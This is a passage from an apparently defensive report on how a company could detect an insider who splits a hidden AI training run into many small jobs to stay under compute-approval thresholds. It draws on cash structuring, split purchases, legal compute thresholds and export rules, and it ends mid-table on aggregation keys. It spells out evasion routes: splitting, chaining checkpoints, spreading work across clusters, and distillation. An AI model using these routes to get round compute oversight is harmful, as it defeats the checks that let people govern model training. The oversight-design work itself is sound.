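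Many of these owners had done what the law prohibits, so the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of the accusations were false. Most of the owners interviewed admitted breaking the law, though some may have admitted too much because agents had told almost none of them about their right to remain silent. The pattern was fairly good evidence that people were avoiding the report, but very poor evidence that they were hiding another crime.

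The sample may also make structuring look more harmless than it usually is. It contained only seizures that rested mainly on structuring, and investigators with evidence of drug dealing could have used the money laundering laws instead, which would have kept those cases out of the sample. The 23 unclear cases matter less, because even if all of them had involved crime, 252 of 301 owners (84%) would still have had no apparent link to crime.

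IRS officials rejected TIGTA's calculation that $17.1 million was due back to the 231 owners, arguing that the law allows structured money to be seized even if it doesn't come from crime. TIGTA answered that, according to the IRS's own manual, the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises. Both were right about the texts they cited. They disagreed about whether an authority should punish people for avoiding a report that would have revealed nothing. An AI company will have to decide the same thing about a researcher who avoided review of a harmless model. It can reasonably object to the avoidance, but it shouldn't assume that the researcher was hiding a secret project.

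### The 2019 reform and changes since

In October 2014, before the audit, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legal money over structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. The agency later wrote to about 1,860 people who might have a claim to money it had taken, inviting them to ask for it back. According to Money Laundering News (2017), members of Congress reintroduced a bill in April 2017, days after the audit came out, to set a limit that the agency couldn't reverse by itself.

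Congress adopted the limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The agency must try to notify the owners within 30 days, and owners can request a hearing to have a court promptly review the seizure. The Act restricts only the IRS and left the offence unchanged.

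Regulators have also tried to reduce the reporting. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks they don't have to separately review a customer after filing a suspicious activity report, or document a decision not to file one. John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*.

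The Treasury set the threshold for currency transaction reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that adjusting for inflation would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023. The number of reports grew by about 62% after fiscal year 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties urged FinCEN's director to raise the threshold, which a pending rule proposal would not do (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the department might combine higher thresholds with credit for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS.

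The cash threshold has gradually come to cover smaller amounts. A threshold in GPU-hours does the opposite, because each new generation of chips does more work in an hour. If a company never updates a limit of 10,000 GPU-hours, employees will gradually be able to train larger models without asking anyone.

The $1,000 threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border replaced a $200 one in September 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. Staff must check the customer's identity and can't just write "known customer" on the report, as PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* explains. Threshold changes are useful to researchers because people who are avoiding a threshold should change their behaviour when it moves.

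### Employees who split purchases

Purchasing resembles approval for computing jobs more closely than banking does, because the limits are internal, the people who avoid them are employees, and someone has to consent before the money is spent. Many US government employees have a purchase card, a charge card for small office expenses that they can use without going through a contracting officer. Purchases up to the "micro-purchase threshold" need little paperwork, but above it the office generally has to seek competing offers. The threshold for most purchases was $10,000 until October 2025, when it rose to $15,000. Unlike the cash threshold, it is reviewed for inflation every five years.

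The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal buying, has long prohibited employees from splitting a need above the threshold into several smaller purchases merely to avoid the requirements for larger ones. The word "merely" makes this a rule about purpose, like the ban on structuring. But while a bank adds up one person's cash over one day, a purchasing officer has to ask what the office needed when it placed the order. If an office needs twenty laptops at $1,000 each, two orders of ten would be a split purchase, even if two employees place them in different weeks. If the office orders ten laptops and then unexpectedly hires ten people three months later, the second order meets a new need.

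This is closer to what an AI company wants to know about a series of jobs, which is whether they belong to one piece of work that somebody planned from the start. It doesn't much matter which employee submitted them or on which day. But a purchasing system can't calculate a need, so auditors usually look for signs of one, such as several payments to the same supplier within a few days that together exceed the limit. Then they ask the employee for an explanation and compare it with the office's plans and orders.

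Audits of purchase cards have found that offices often can't prove anyone gave approval. In *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), GAO's auditors took a random sample of federal card transactions made between July 2005 and June 2006. They checked whether someone had properly authorised each purchase and whether a person other than the cardholder had confirmed that the goods arrived. They estimated that about 41% of transactions failed at least one check. The figure was 48% in a second sample, of purchases above $2,500, then the micro-purchase threshold.

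These figures measure missing evidence, not splitting, and some of the purchases without a record were no doubt proper. They are still a warning to anyone designing an approval rule, because if nearly half the purchases above the limit lack proof of authorisation or delivery, an employee who wants to avoid scrutiny has little need to split purchases. A scheduler can enforce approval better than a card system because it can refuse to start a large job until the approval is on file.

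### Counting the excess below a threshold

Auditors who look at individual cases learn little about how common avoidance is. Economists estimate this with a bunching test, which compares the number of items just below a threshold with the number expected if the threshold made no difference. Emmanuel Saez applied this idea to reported incomes in the United States in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010). He found a cluster at the income where a tax credit for low earners reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed, who have more control over the income they report than employees do. Researchers who request computing time are in a similar position to the self-employed because they choose the size of each job.

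To run the test on a cluster, an analyst sorts jobs by the GPU-hours requested and counts them in bands of equal width. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold and extends it across the bands nearby. The gap between the actual count and the curve is the estimate of how many jobs the threshold affected. Here are invented figures for three months on the cluster with a 10,000 GPU-hour threshold, where the fitted curve falls by about 15% from each band to the next:

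| GPU-hours requested | Jobs expected from the curve | Jobs counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,001–8,000 | 145 | 143 | −2 |
| 8,001–9,000 | 123 | 126 | +3 |
| 9,001–10,000 | 104 | 190 | +86 |
| 10,001–11,000 | 89 | 42 | −47 |
| 11,001–12,000 | 75 | 52 | −23 |
| 12,001–13,000 | 64 | 66 | +2 |

A count with an expected value of 104 will often be ten or so higher or lower by chance, so an excess of 86 is far too large to be luck. Another 70 jobs are missing just above the threshold. Most likely, dozens of researchers who would have asked for 10,500 or 11,500 GPU-hours trimmed their requests to 10,000. The company might want to find out why researchers avoid the approval process, but nobody here appears to have avoided review of a very large run.

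The hidden run of 72 jobs from the earlier example would raise the excess in the 9,001–10,000 band from 86 to 158. It wouldn't add to the shortage above the band, because the undivided job would have been 720,000 GPU-hours, far outside the table. An excess much larger than the shortage is therefore a reason to look for large runs that were split up. It isn't proof, because people also like round numbers. Somebody would ask for a thousand chips for ten hours, which is exactly 10,000 GPU-hours, even if there were no threshold.

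The best way to deal with the problem of round numbers is to compare the counts before and after a threshold is introduced. Jan Palguta and Filip Pertold did this in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), a study of public contracts in the Czech Republic, where a reform had introduced thresholds based on a contract's anticipated value. Officials could choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below the thresholds, while larger contracts had to go through more open competition. Officials estimate the value before any firm has bid, so they can easily adjust it.

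Palguta and Pertold found that contracts began to cluster just below the thresholds after the reform introduced them. A preference for round numbers can't explain this, because the numbers were just as round before. They also found that contracts in the affected range went more often to firms with anonymous owners, which was possible because Czech law then allowed companies to issue shares without recording who held them. An anonymous owner isn't proof of corruption, but the result suggests that some officials lowered contract values in order to choose the winner. Most of the American shopkeepers, by contrast, seem to have been hiding nothing worse than their bank deposits. The harm from avoidance depends on what people can do once they are below the limit. The shopkeepers mainly avoided a form, while Czech officials gained control over who could compete for public money.

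A company could make the same comparison by keeping job records from before it introduces a threshold, or by seeing what happens when it changes one. If the limit moves from 10,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours and the cluster of jobs moves with it, the limit is the cause. If the cluster stays at 10,000, people probably just prefer a round number.

The test has two serious weaknesses for catching an insider. It gives only a count for the whole cluster, so it doesn't identify which of the 190 jobs in the band are among the 86 extra ones. It also covers only jobs near the threshold. Someone who splits a run into jobs far below 10,000 GPU-hours adds nothing to that band, and those jobs blend in with the many small ones a cluster runs every day. The IRS's investigators had a similar problem. Almost nine in ten of the seizure documents that TIGTA read listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, so the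 audit contains very little about people who stayed well below the limit.

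## What counts as one training run in AI rules

Splitting a training run into very small jobs gets past a check that looks at jobs one at a time, but not a rule that adds the jobs together. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York set thresholds for the total computing used to train a model, not for the size of each job, so a developer that trains a model in 700 jobs has the same duties as one that trains it in a single job.

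Lawmakers then have to decide whether the compute total includes later improvements to the model, generating data with another model, training that other model, and failed attempts. A developer can do any amount of the work that lawmakers leave out without getting closer to the threshold.

### The thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks to society, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to show that a model above the threshold isn't dangerous, and the Commission can apply the same requirements to a dangerous model below it.

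The hidden run in the invented example used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. On the same chips, 10^25 FLOP would take about 6.9 million GPU-hours, or nearly 700 jobs at that company's approval threshold. The legal limits are therefore much too high for a company to use as its own approval threshold, but the rules' methods for adding up compute are more useful.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) says it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data after pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. No known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the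 order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate test for models trained on a larger model's outputs. The governor signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

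| Rule | Threshold | Later fine-tuning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Counts | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Unclear | Ended in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Has its own threshold | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Counts | In force since January 2026 |
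| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Follows California's approach | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Which computing belongs to a model

Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the front of the EU's AI Act, gives some guidance on what to count. The total covers the computing used in activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model).

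The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer does to its model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. A developer therefore has little room to restart the count by renaming a later version. A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

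*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact test. A piece of computing counts if it directly changes the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Four outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the views in it are theirs, not the Commission's.

One test case was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for good continuations and only about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result. A regulator that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computing. The search counts under the second question, because the positions it produced were suited to the program at that point in its training and would have been of little use to another model.

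Under the same test, ordinary synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer can store it and use it to train other models. It is also hard to measure, since a developer may generate a hundred answers to keep one. But Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so this exclusion is difficult to reconcile with the lawmakers' explanation.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry that developers will take advantage of any narrow definition, so they would count all the computing and technical costs of developing the final system, including data preparation and abandoned work. They would exempt only freely available resources and work done solely to reduce risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to file an itemised report that auditors can check, justifying each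 estimate and exemption. The other principles are to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and to update both regularly.

The two proposals treat several kinds of computing differently:

| Computing | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning of the final model | Counts | Counts |
| Data the model generates for its own training | Counts | Counts |
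| Reusable data written by another model | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Abandoned branches of the run | Don't count | Count |
| Another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Its original training counts | Doesn't count |
| Fine-tuning done only to make the model safer | Counts | Exempt |

Much of the disagreement over abandoned branches comes from different goals for the compute total. Erben and colleagues want it to predict what the final model can do, and an abandoned branch adds nothing to that. Casper and colleagues want a total that is hard to manipulate, and a developer allowed to leave out abandoned branches has a reason to label a lot of work as abandoned. A company worried about its own insiders is closer to Casper and colleagues' position, because an abandoned branch still used the company's chips and, unless someone deleted it, left a trained model on disk that nobody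 reviewed.

The exemption for open resources could let a developer publicly release a partly trained model, then continue training it and count only the continuation. Casper and colleagues would therefore let regulators count anything the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. They also treat companies that have a formal agreement to work together on a model as one developer, which stops those companies from dividing a run between them.

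### Adding to a finished model

Pistillo and Villalobos use an example to explain why an unclear rule on fine-tuning matters. A developer has a model somewhat below a legal compute threshold and wants a better one. Training the better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but the developer could instead keep improving the existing model. If that later work doesn't count, the model's compute total never changes. An insider can stay under an internal approval threshold in a similar way, by starting each small job from the last job's checkpoint.

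Fine-tuning used to take little computing compared with pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimated that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, used about 1% as much computing as the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then used around 20% of the computing for its reasoning model R1 on the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues wrote that they probably wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier. A rule that ignores fine-tuning could therefore have gone from a harmless simplification to a serious omission within a year.

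One remedy is to leave fine-tuning out of the count only when it is small. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raises performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much computing as the initial training. They recommended that the US order count fine-tuning that uses more than 15% as much computing as the initial training.

An exemption like this needs its own aggregation rule. If a model is trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 1.2 × 10^25, which is 13% of the original, the real total is just over 10^26, but the official total stays below it because the fine-tuning is exempt. The error is small if this happens once. But if regulators compared each round of fine-tuning with the 15% limit separately, ten such rounds would more than double the computing in the model, and none of the added computing would count. Erben and colleagues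 also propose an exemption, for items that use less than 20% of the total, but they apply the limit to all the small items together, which avoids this problem.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A separate threshold is useful when the original model is already over the limit, because the combined total is then over the limit too, however small the added job. For example, if the original used 2 × 10^26 operations, any addition leaves the total above 10^26.

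### Getting more from less training

Some techniques make a model more capable without much more training, so even an accurate compute total would understate what the model can do. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a more capable "teacher". If only the new model's own training counts, the total leaves out most of the computing behind its abilities. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. In their example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, one of its teachers. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, left out the teacher's training in its 2024 accounting advice, whereas the Commission's draft guidelines of June 2025 counted it.

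Pistillo and Villalobos would correct the total instead, by estimating how much computing the technique saved:

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a model | A new model learns from an existing one | Up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | A developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues | 20% to 76% of training compute |
| More computing in use | The finished model works longer on each answer | About 100 times less training, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer |

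Under Pistillo and Villalobos's approach, a distilled model that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as up to 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The approach is hard to apply because estimates of the compute saved vary widely. An expanded model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10^24 if the technique saved 20%, which is below the EU threshold, and as 2.5 × 10^25 if it saved 76%, which is above it. They acknowledge that the experiments behind the figures weren't designed to measure savings.

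A company can control its own staff without such estimates by requiring approval to use one of its most capable models as a teacher, however little computing the student model needs.

### Cost as a separate trigger

Developers can often use more money in place of computing, or more computing in place of money. Training material written by people is expensive but uses no computing, while synthetic data is cheap but uses a lot. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend two thresholds, one for cost and one for compute, with legal duties applying when a developer reaches either. A developer who stays under one limit by shifting work between machines and people would then tend to reach the other. Having two thresholds also helps when a developer lacks information about one of them. For example, a developer who pays another company to run its models may not know how much computing this took but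 will certainly have an invoice showing the cost.

SB 1047 instead covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which would make 10^26 cost about $70 million. By that estimate, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold by about 40% and still been exempt. They also estimate that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so this gap would have widened each year.

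Inside a company, a cost trigger would mostly catch computing that never passes through the scheduler, such as chips a team rents from an outside provider on its own budget.

### The planned total

If a developer had to ask for approval only when its running total reached the threshold, it could obey an aggregation rule and still ask after most of the work was done. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or it becomes known that it will. California's law similarly covers a developer who has started training and intends to use enough computing power to exceed the limit.

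It isn't obvious when a developer knows that a run will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues listed six possible points, the earliest when the data centre is planned, up to a year before training, and the latest when the run ends. Earlier notice gives regulators more time but rests on rougher estimates. Erben and colleagues preferred the point at which the developer commits the chips, usually no more than a few weeks before the main training starts, because the estimate is then fairly certain and the developer hasn't yet done most of the computing. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which a model never stops changing and there is no single moment of commitment. For that case, the paper's suggestion is that the duty to notify should begin when the developer commits to a plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period.

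A rule based on the planned total works well for split runs. The insider in the invented example knows before starting the first of the 72 jobs that the work will need 720,000 GPU-hours. If company policy requires approval at that point, the insider breaks it by starting the first job, before the combined compute reaches the threshold.

### Checking a declared total

A developer who wants to avoid the rules may report a run but understate its size, or not report it at all. Erben and colleagues discuss ways of checking for both.

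For a declared run, they would require two estimates made by different methods. The first is the calculation from chips, time and speed that gave about 10^24 FLOP for the hidden run. The second multiplies the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. For a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, this also gives about 10^24 FLOP.

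The two methods rarely agree exactly, and in a comparison of 23 estimates they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two as the official total and treat a difference of more than ten times as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. If a developer reports only one of 72 jobs in its chip estimate but describes the finished model honestly, the two estimates will differ by a factor of about 72. Leaving out half the jobs produces a factor of two, which can also arise innocently, so the check catches large omissions but misses moderate ones. It also fails if the developer falsifies both sets of figures consistently.

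Regulators could get independent figures from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer might spread a run over several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it hard for the EU to demand the records. The figures are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

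An undeclared run has no reported total to check, so regulators would have to start with the hardware or the finished model. They could make cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks do, or keep a register of large clusters. The 2023 US order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 of the invented company's chips. Regulators could also investigate models that perform much better than their reported computing would predict, and protect employees who report violations. Chips that securely log their own activity might eventually do more, but the technology isn't ready.

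A company can look for a hidden run more easily than a regulator can, because it owns the scheduler's records and can read them without a new law. But the performance-based test won't help if the insider never shows the model to anyone.

### Adding up data centres: the US export rule of November 2026

US export controls apply to hardware rather than models, and officials have had to decide which chips to add together. The rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the best AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Demand for the chips grew in nearby countries such as Malaysia, where data centres served Chinese customers.

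The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing is significant above 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS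 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. That is about 16,000 units per chip.

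BIS anticipated that an operator might divide the chips between buildings. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The following cases all concern one Chinese customer who rents H100s:

| Chips rented | Units added together | Above 12 million? |
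|---|---|---|
| 800 in one data centre | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 400 in each of two linked data centres | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 700 directly and 100 through a reseller, in one data centre | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 400 in each of two unconnected data centres | 6.4 million in each | Apparently not |
| 700 in one data centre, for three years | 11.2 million | No |

The reseller makes no difference because the rule covers indirect access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review (2026). Splitting work between two unconnected data centres seems to escape the rule, much as a customer who uses two banks escapes the cash report. Training a single large model this way would normally be hard because the chips need a fast connection to work in step. The gap is more serious for many small experiments or for running finished models, which don't need that connection.

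It is less clear whether the centre should add together different customers' computing. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering computing for "companies" from the listed countries, while National Law Review describes it as covering computing for "a company". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 chips in one building, the first reading would require a licence and the second would not. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues and suggests that the industry comment on them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

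The supplier's duty depends on knowledge, as a bank's duty to add up deposits does, but BIS defines knowledge more broadly. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it includes awareness that something is highly probable. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries. If the centre refuses to answer or cannot answer adequately, the supplier has to resolve the doubt, or officials will presume that it knew. The duty also continues after the sale, because an operator that starts serving such customers with chips it already owns needs a licence too.

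The rule measures capacity at one moment, but total compute grows over time. A customer who rented just under 750 chips for a year would have about 6.6 million GPU-hours. At the speed and efficiency assumed in the invented example, that is about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for a whole model. If the customer kept the chips for two years, the total would be nearly twice the threshold, and the customer still wouldn't need a licence.

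An earlier BIS rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, would have let suppliers send each recipient up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for small orders. Larger orders would have counted towards a limit for the destination country, or for the company if it had a special authorisation. BIS explained in its published answers to questions that a company's chips would stop counting towards the country's limit once the company had its own. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in its November 2026 rule.

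A yearly limit per recipient applies wherever the buyer puts the chips, so splitting them between two unconnected buildings would have made no difference. But the limit resets each January, when chips bought in December are still running. It also depends on identifying the real recipient, because related buyers that appeared separate would each have had their own allowance. The 2026 rule has no yearly reset and takes the customer's parent company into account, but not how long the customer uses the chips.

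Lawyers have also questioned whether BIS had the power to regulate rentals. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also doesn't define "remote access". BIS nevertheless maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's article mocks as a surprise to the companies involved. A company that changes its own approval rule can avoid a similar dispute by announcing the date from which it will count past jobs toward the total.

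### What a company can borrow

The most useful idea in the AI laws is to count compute by model. A sweep that produces two hundred small models then has two hundred small totals, while the hidden run's 72 jobs add up to 720,000 GPU-hours. The laws leave it to the developer's own records to show which jobs contributed to which model, so the company needs to track this. It should also count abandoned branches, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

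Compute added to a model later should count toward the threshold as well. If the company counts everything that ever went into its best model, even a one-hour experiment will be over the threshold. If it counts only the new job, an employee can keep improving the model in small steps without another approval. A workable compromise is to count everything since the last approval. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 GPU-hours and a reviewer approved a model in March. If staff have since added 6,000 and then 5,000 GPU-hours, the total is 11,000 and the model needs another review. Any allowance for minor work should apply to all the minor work combined.

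The export rule's treatment of linked data centres is a useful model for a company that rents chips from several cloud providers. If each provider's scheduler compares only its own jobs with the threshold, an employee can split the hidden run equally between two clusters, and each will show only 360,000 GPU-hours. The company should add the hours together. It has less reason than BIS to require a network link first, because someone can copy a checkpoint from one cluster to another and continue training there, even if the two never work on the same job at the same time.

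## Adding up the jobs of a person, a project or a model

A company that adds jobs together keeps a running total of GPU-hours for each person, project or model. Someone must approve any job that would push a total over a limit, even if the job itself is tiny. Each of the hidden run's 72 jobs stays within a threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours, but the first two already total 20,000.

Adding up jobs would stop splitting completely if the company always knew which jobs to add together. In practice, it has to choose an aggregation key, which is what jobs must have in common to be counted together, as well as a period and a limit that don't stop ordinary research.

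### A total for the last 30 days

Banks total cash transactions separately for each business day. If a company totals compute use over fixed periods in the same way, an employee can split work across the boundary between two periods. Under a limit of 10,000 GPU-hours per calendar month, they could use 10,000 on 31 May and another 10,000 on 1 June. A rolling window prevents this because it always covers the same length of time up to the present, such as the last 30 days.

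At time *t*, with a window of length *W*, the total for one key is a sum over all jobs that share the key:

total = sum of [ chips × max(0, min(end, *t*) − max(start, *t* − *W*)) ]

For each job, the formula counts only the hours that fall inside the window and multiplies them by the number of chips. A job that finished before the window began counts as zero. The scheduler then asks for approval of a new job if

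total + hours still to come from running and waiting jobs + (chips × hours requested) > limit

Without the middle term, an employee whose total was zero could submit 72 jobs in the same minute, and all would pass because none had run yet.

In this invented example, the limit is 10,000 GPU-hours. It is noon on 30 June, so the window began at noon on 31 May.

| Job | Chips | When it ran | GPU-hours that count |
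|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 31 May, 7:00 to 17:00 | 2,500 (only the five hours after noon) |
| B | 200 | 12 June, for 20 hours | 4,000 |
| C | 100 | Started at 6:00 today, for 20 hours | 600 used and 1,400 to come |

These add up to 8,500. If the employee now asks for another 2,000, the sum is 10,500 and someone has to approve the job. By 5 p.m., job A has left the window and the sum has fallen to 6,000, so the same request needs no approval.

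The scheduler should replace requested hours with actual hours when a job ends early. This matters more now that some jobs are submitted by coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands on a person's behalf. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, analysed 26 days of records from a Harvard University research cluster and found that agents cancelled 10.3% of the jobs they submitted, while people cancelled 2.3%.

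### What the scheduler has to record

To calculate these totals, the company needs each job's chip count, start time, end time and key. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, records most of this. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that reads Slurm's accounting records, lists more than 100 fields, including the user, the account the job ran under (often a project or research group), the resources Slurm allocated, the working directory and the command used to submit the job. *sacct* can also trim job times to fit a chosen period, as the formula requires.

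Two of the command's default settings can make a total too low. It lists only jobs from the cluster where someone runs it, so a company with several clusters has to ask for all of them. And if Slurm puts a job back in the queue and runs it again, the command shows only the latest record unless the user asks for duplicates. If the 30-day run were a single job that restarted after each of 14 evenly spaced failures, the default listing would show only the last stretch, about a fifteenth of the GPU-hours.

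Slurm has no field for the checkpoint that a job loaded or the agent that launched it. A company could put this information in the job's comment if it sets Slurm to store comments. Slurm also has a second comment field that only an administrator can fill in, which is a better place for an approval number.

Companies need the same records for rented clusters. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how compute providers could help regulators, providers can also use data they largely already have to tell whether a workload looks like training. But the provider may only know which company is paying, so the company has to match each job to an employee itself.

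### How high the limit has to be

If the company applied its threshold of 10,000 GPU-hours to each person's total over the last 30 days, the insider would need 72 months (six years) to finish the hidden run, and few people would want the model by then.

Unfortunately the limit would also stop nearly everyone else. The invented cluster can deliver 72 million GPU-hours a month. If 500 researchers keep it busy, they average 144,000 each, more than 14 times the limit. Reviewers would have to approve almost all the work on the cluster and would probably stop reading the requests. The limit has to be above ordinary use, and then it gives the insider more room too:

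| Limit per person per 30 days | Compared with average use | Time for one person to finish the hidden run | People needed to finish it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7% | 72 months | 72 |
| 144,000 | 100% | 5 months | 5 |
| 200,000 | 139% | 3.6 months | 4 |
| 400,000 | 278% | 1.8 months | 2 |

With a workable limit of 200,000, one person can finish in about four months without asking for approval. Limiting each person's total therefore delays a hidden run but doesn't stop a patient insider from finishing it. The delay still has some value because it gives colleagues three more months to notice, and the insider might change jobs or lose interest.

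The table is for an insider who uses the cluster for nothing else. Someone who also does an average amount of ordinary work has 56,000 GPU-hours a month left under the 200,000 limit, and needs almost 13 months. Dropping the ordinary work would be faster, but a manager would eventually ask about the missing results.

Average use is a poor guide for setting the limit, because people use clusters very unevenly. At Harvard, 1,611 users consumed 724,120 GPU-hours in the 26 days that Zheng and colleagues studied, or about 450 each. At most 72 of them could have used 10,000 GPU-hours, so a limit at that level would have affected fewer than one in twenty users there, though it would stop nearly everyone at the invented company. A company can look up the distribution in its own records. If it set the limit at a level that nine in ten of its 500 researchers normally stay below, about 50 people a month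 would need approval, which a few reviewers could handle.

The company can also lower the limit by leaving approved work out of the total. Suppose large approved runs and projects with pre-approved caps take up 70% of the cluster. The remaining 30% comes to 43,200 GPU-hours per researcher per month. A limit of 60,000 is then above ordinary use, and the hidden run takes a year.

Lengthening the window creates a problem whether or not the limit grows with it. If the limit grows in proportion, 200,000 GPU-hours in 30 days becomes 2.4 million in 360 days, and the insider can do the whole hidden run in a month without asking for approval. If the limit stays at 200,000, an average researcher uses it up in six weeks. Researchers keep needing compute, so a per-person total has to drop old jobs at some point. Work on a single model ends, so a model's total can include every job, with no window.

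### Four aggregation keys

The obvious keys are the person who submits a job, the project that pays for it, the model it trains, and the data or code it uses. Each joins some jobs that don't belong together and separates some that do:

| Key | Split run it catches | Split run it misses | Honest work it wrongly joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One employee's jobs, whatever the employee says they are for | Jobs from several people who each stay under the limit | A busy researcher's unrelated experiments |
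| Project | Jobs that several team members submit to one project | Jobs charged to a different project, or to several | Separate studies within a large team |
| Model lineage | Jobs that continue one another, at any pace and under any name | A new model that learns from an old one's outputs, or a checkpoint with no record | Experiments that start from the same base model |
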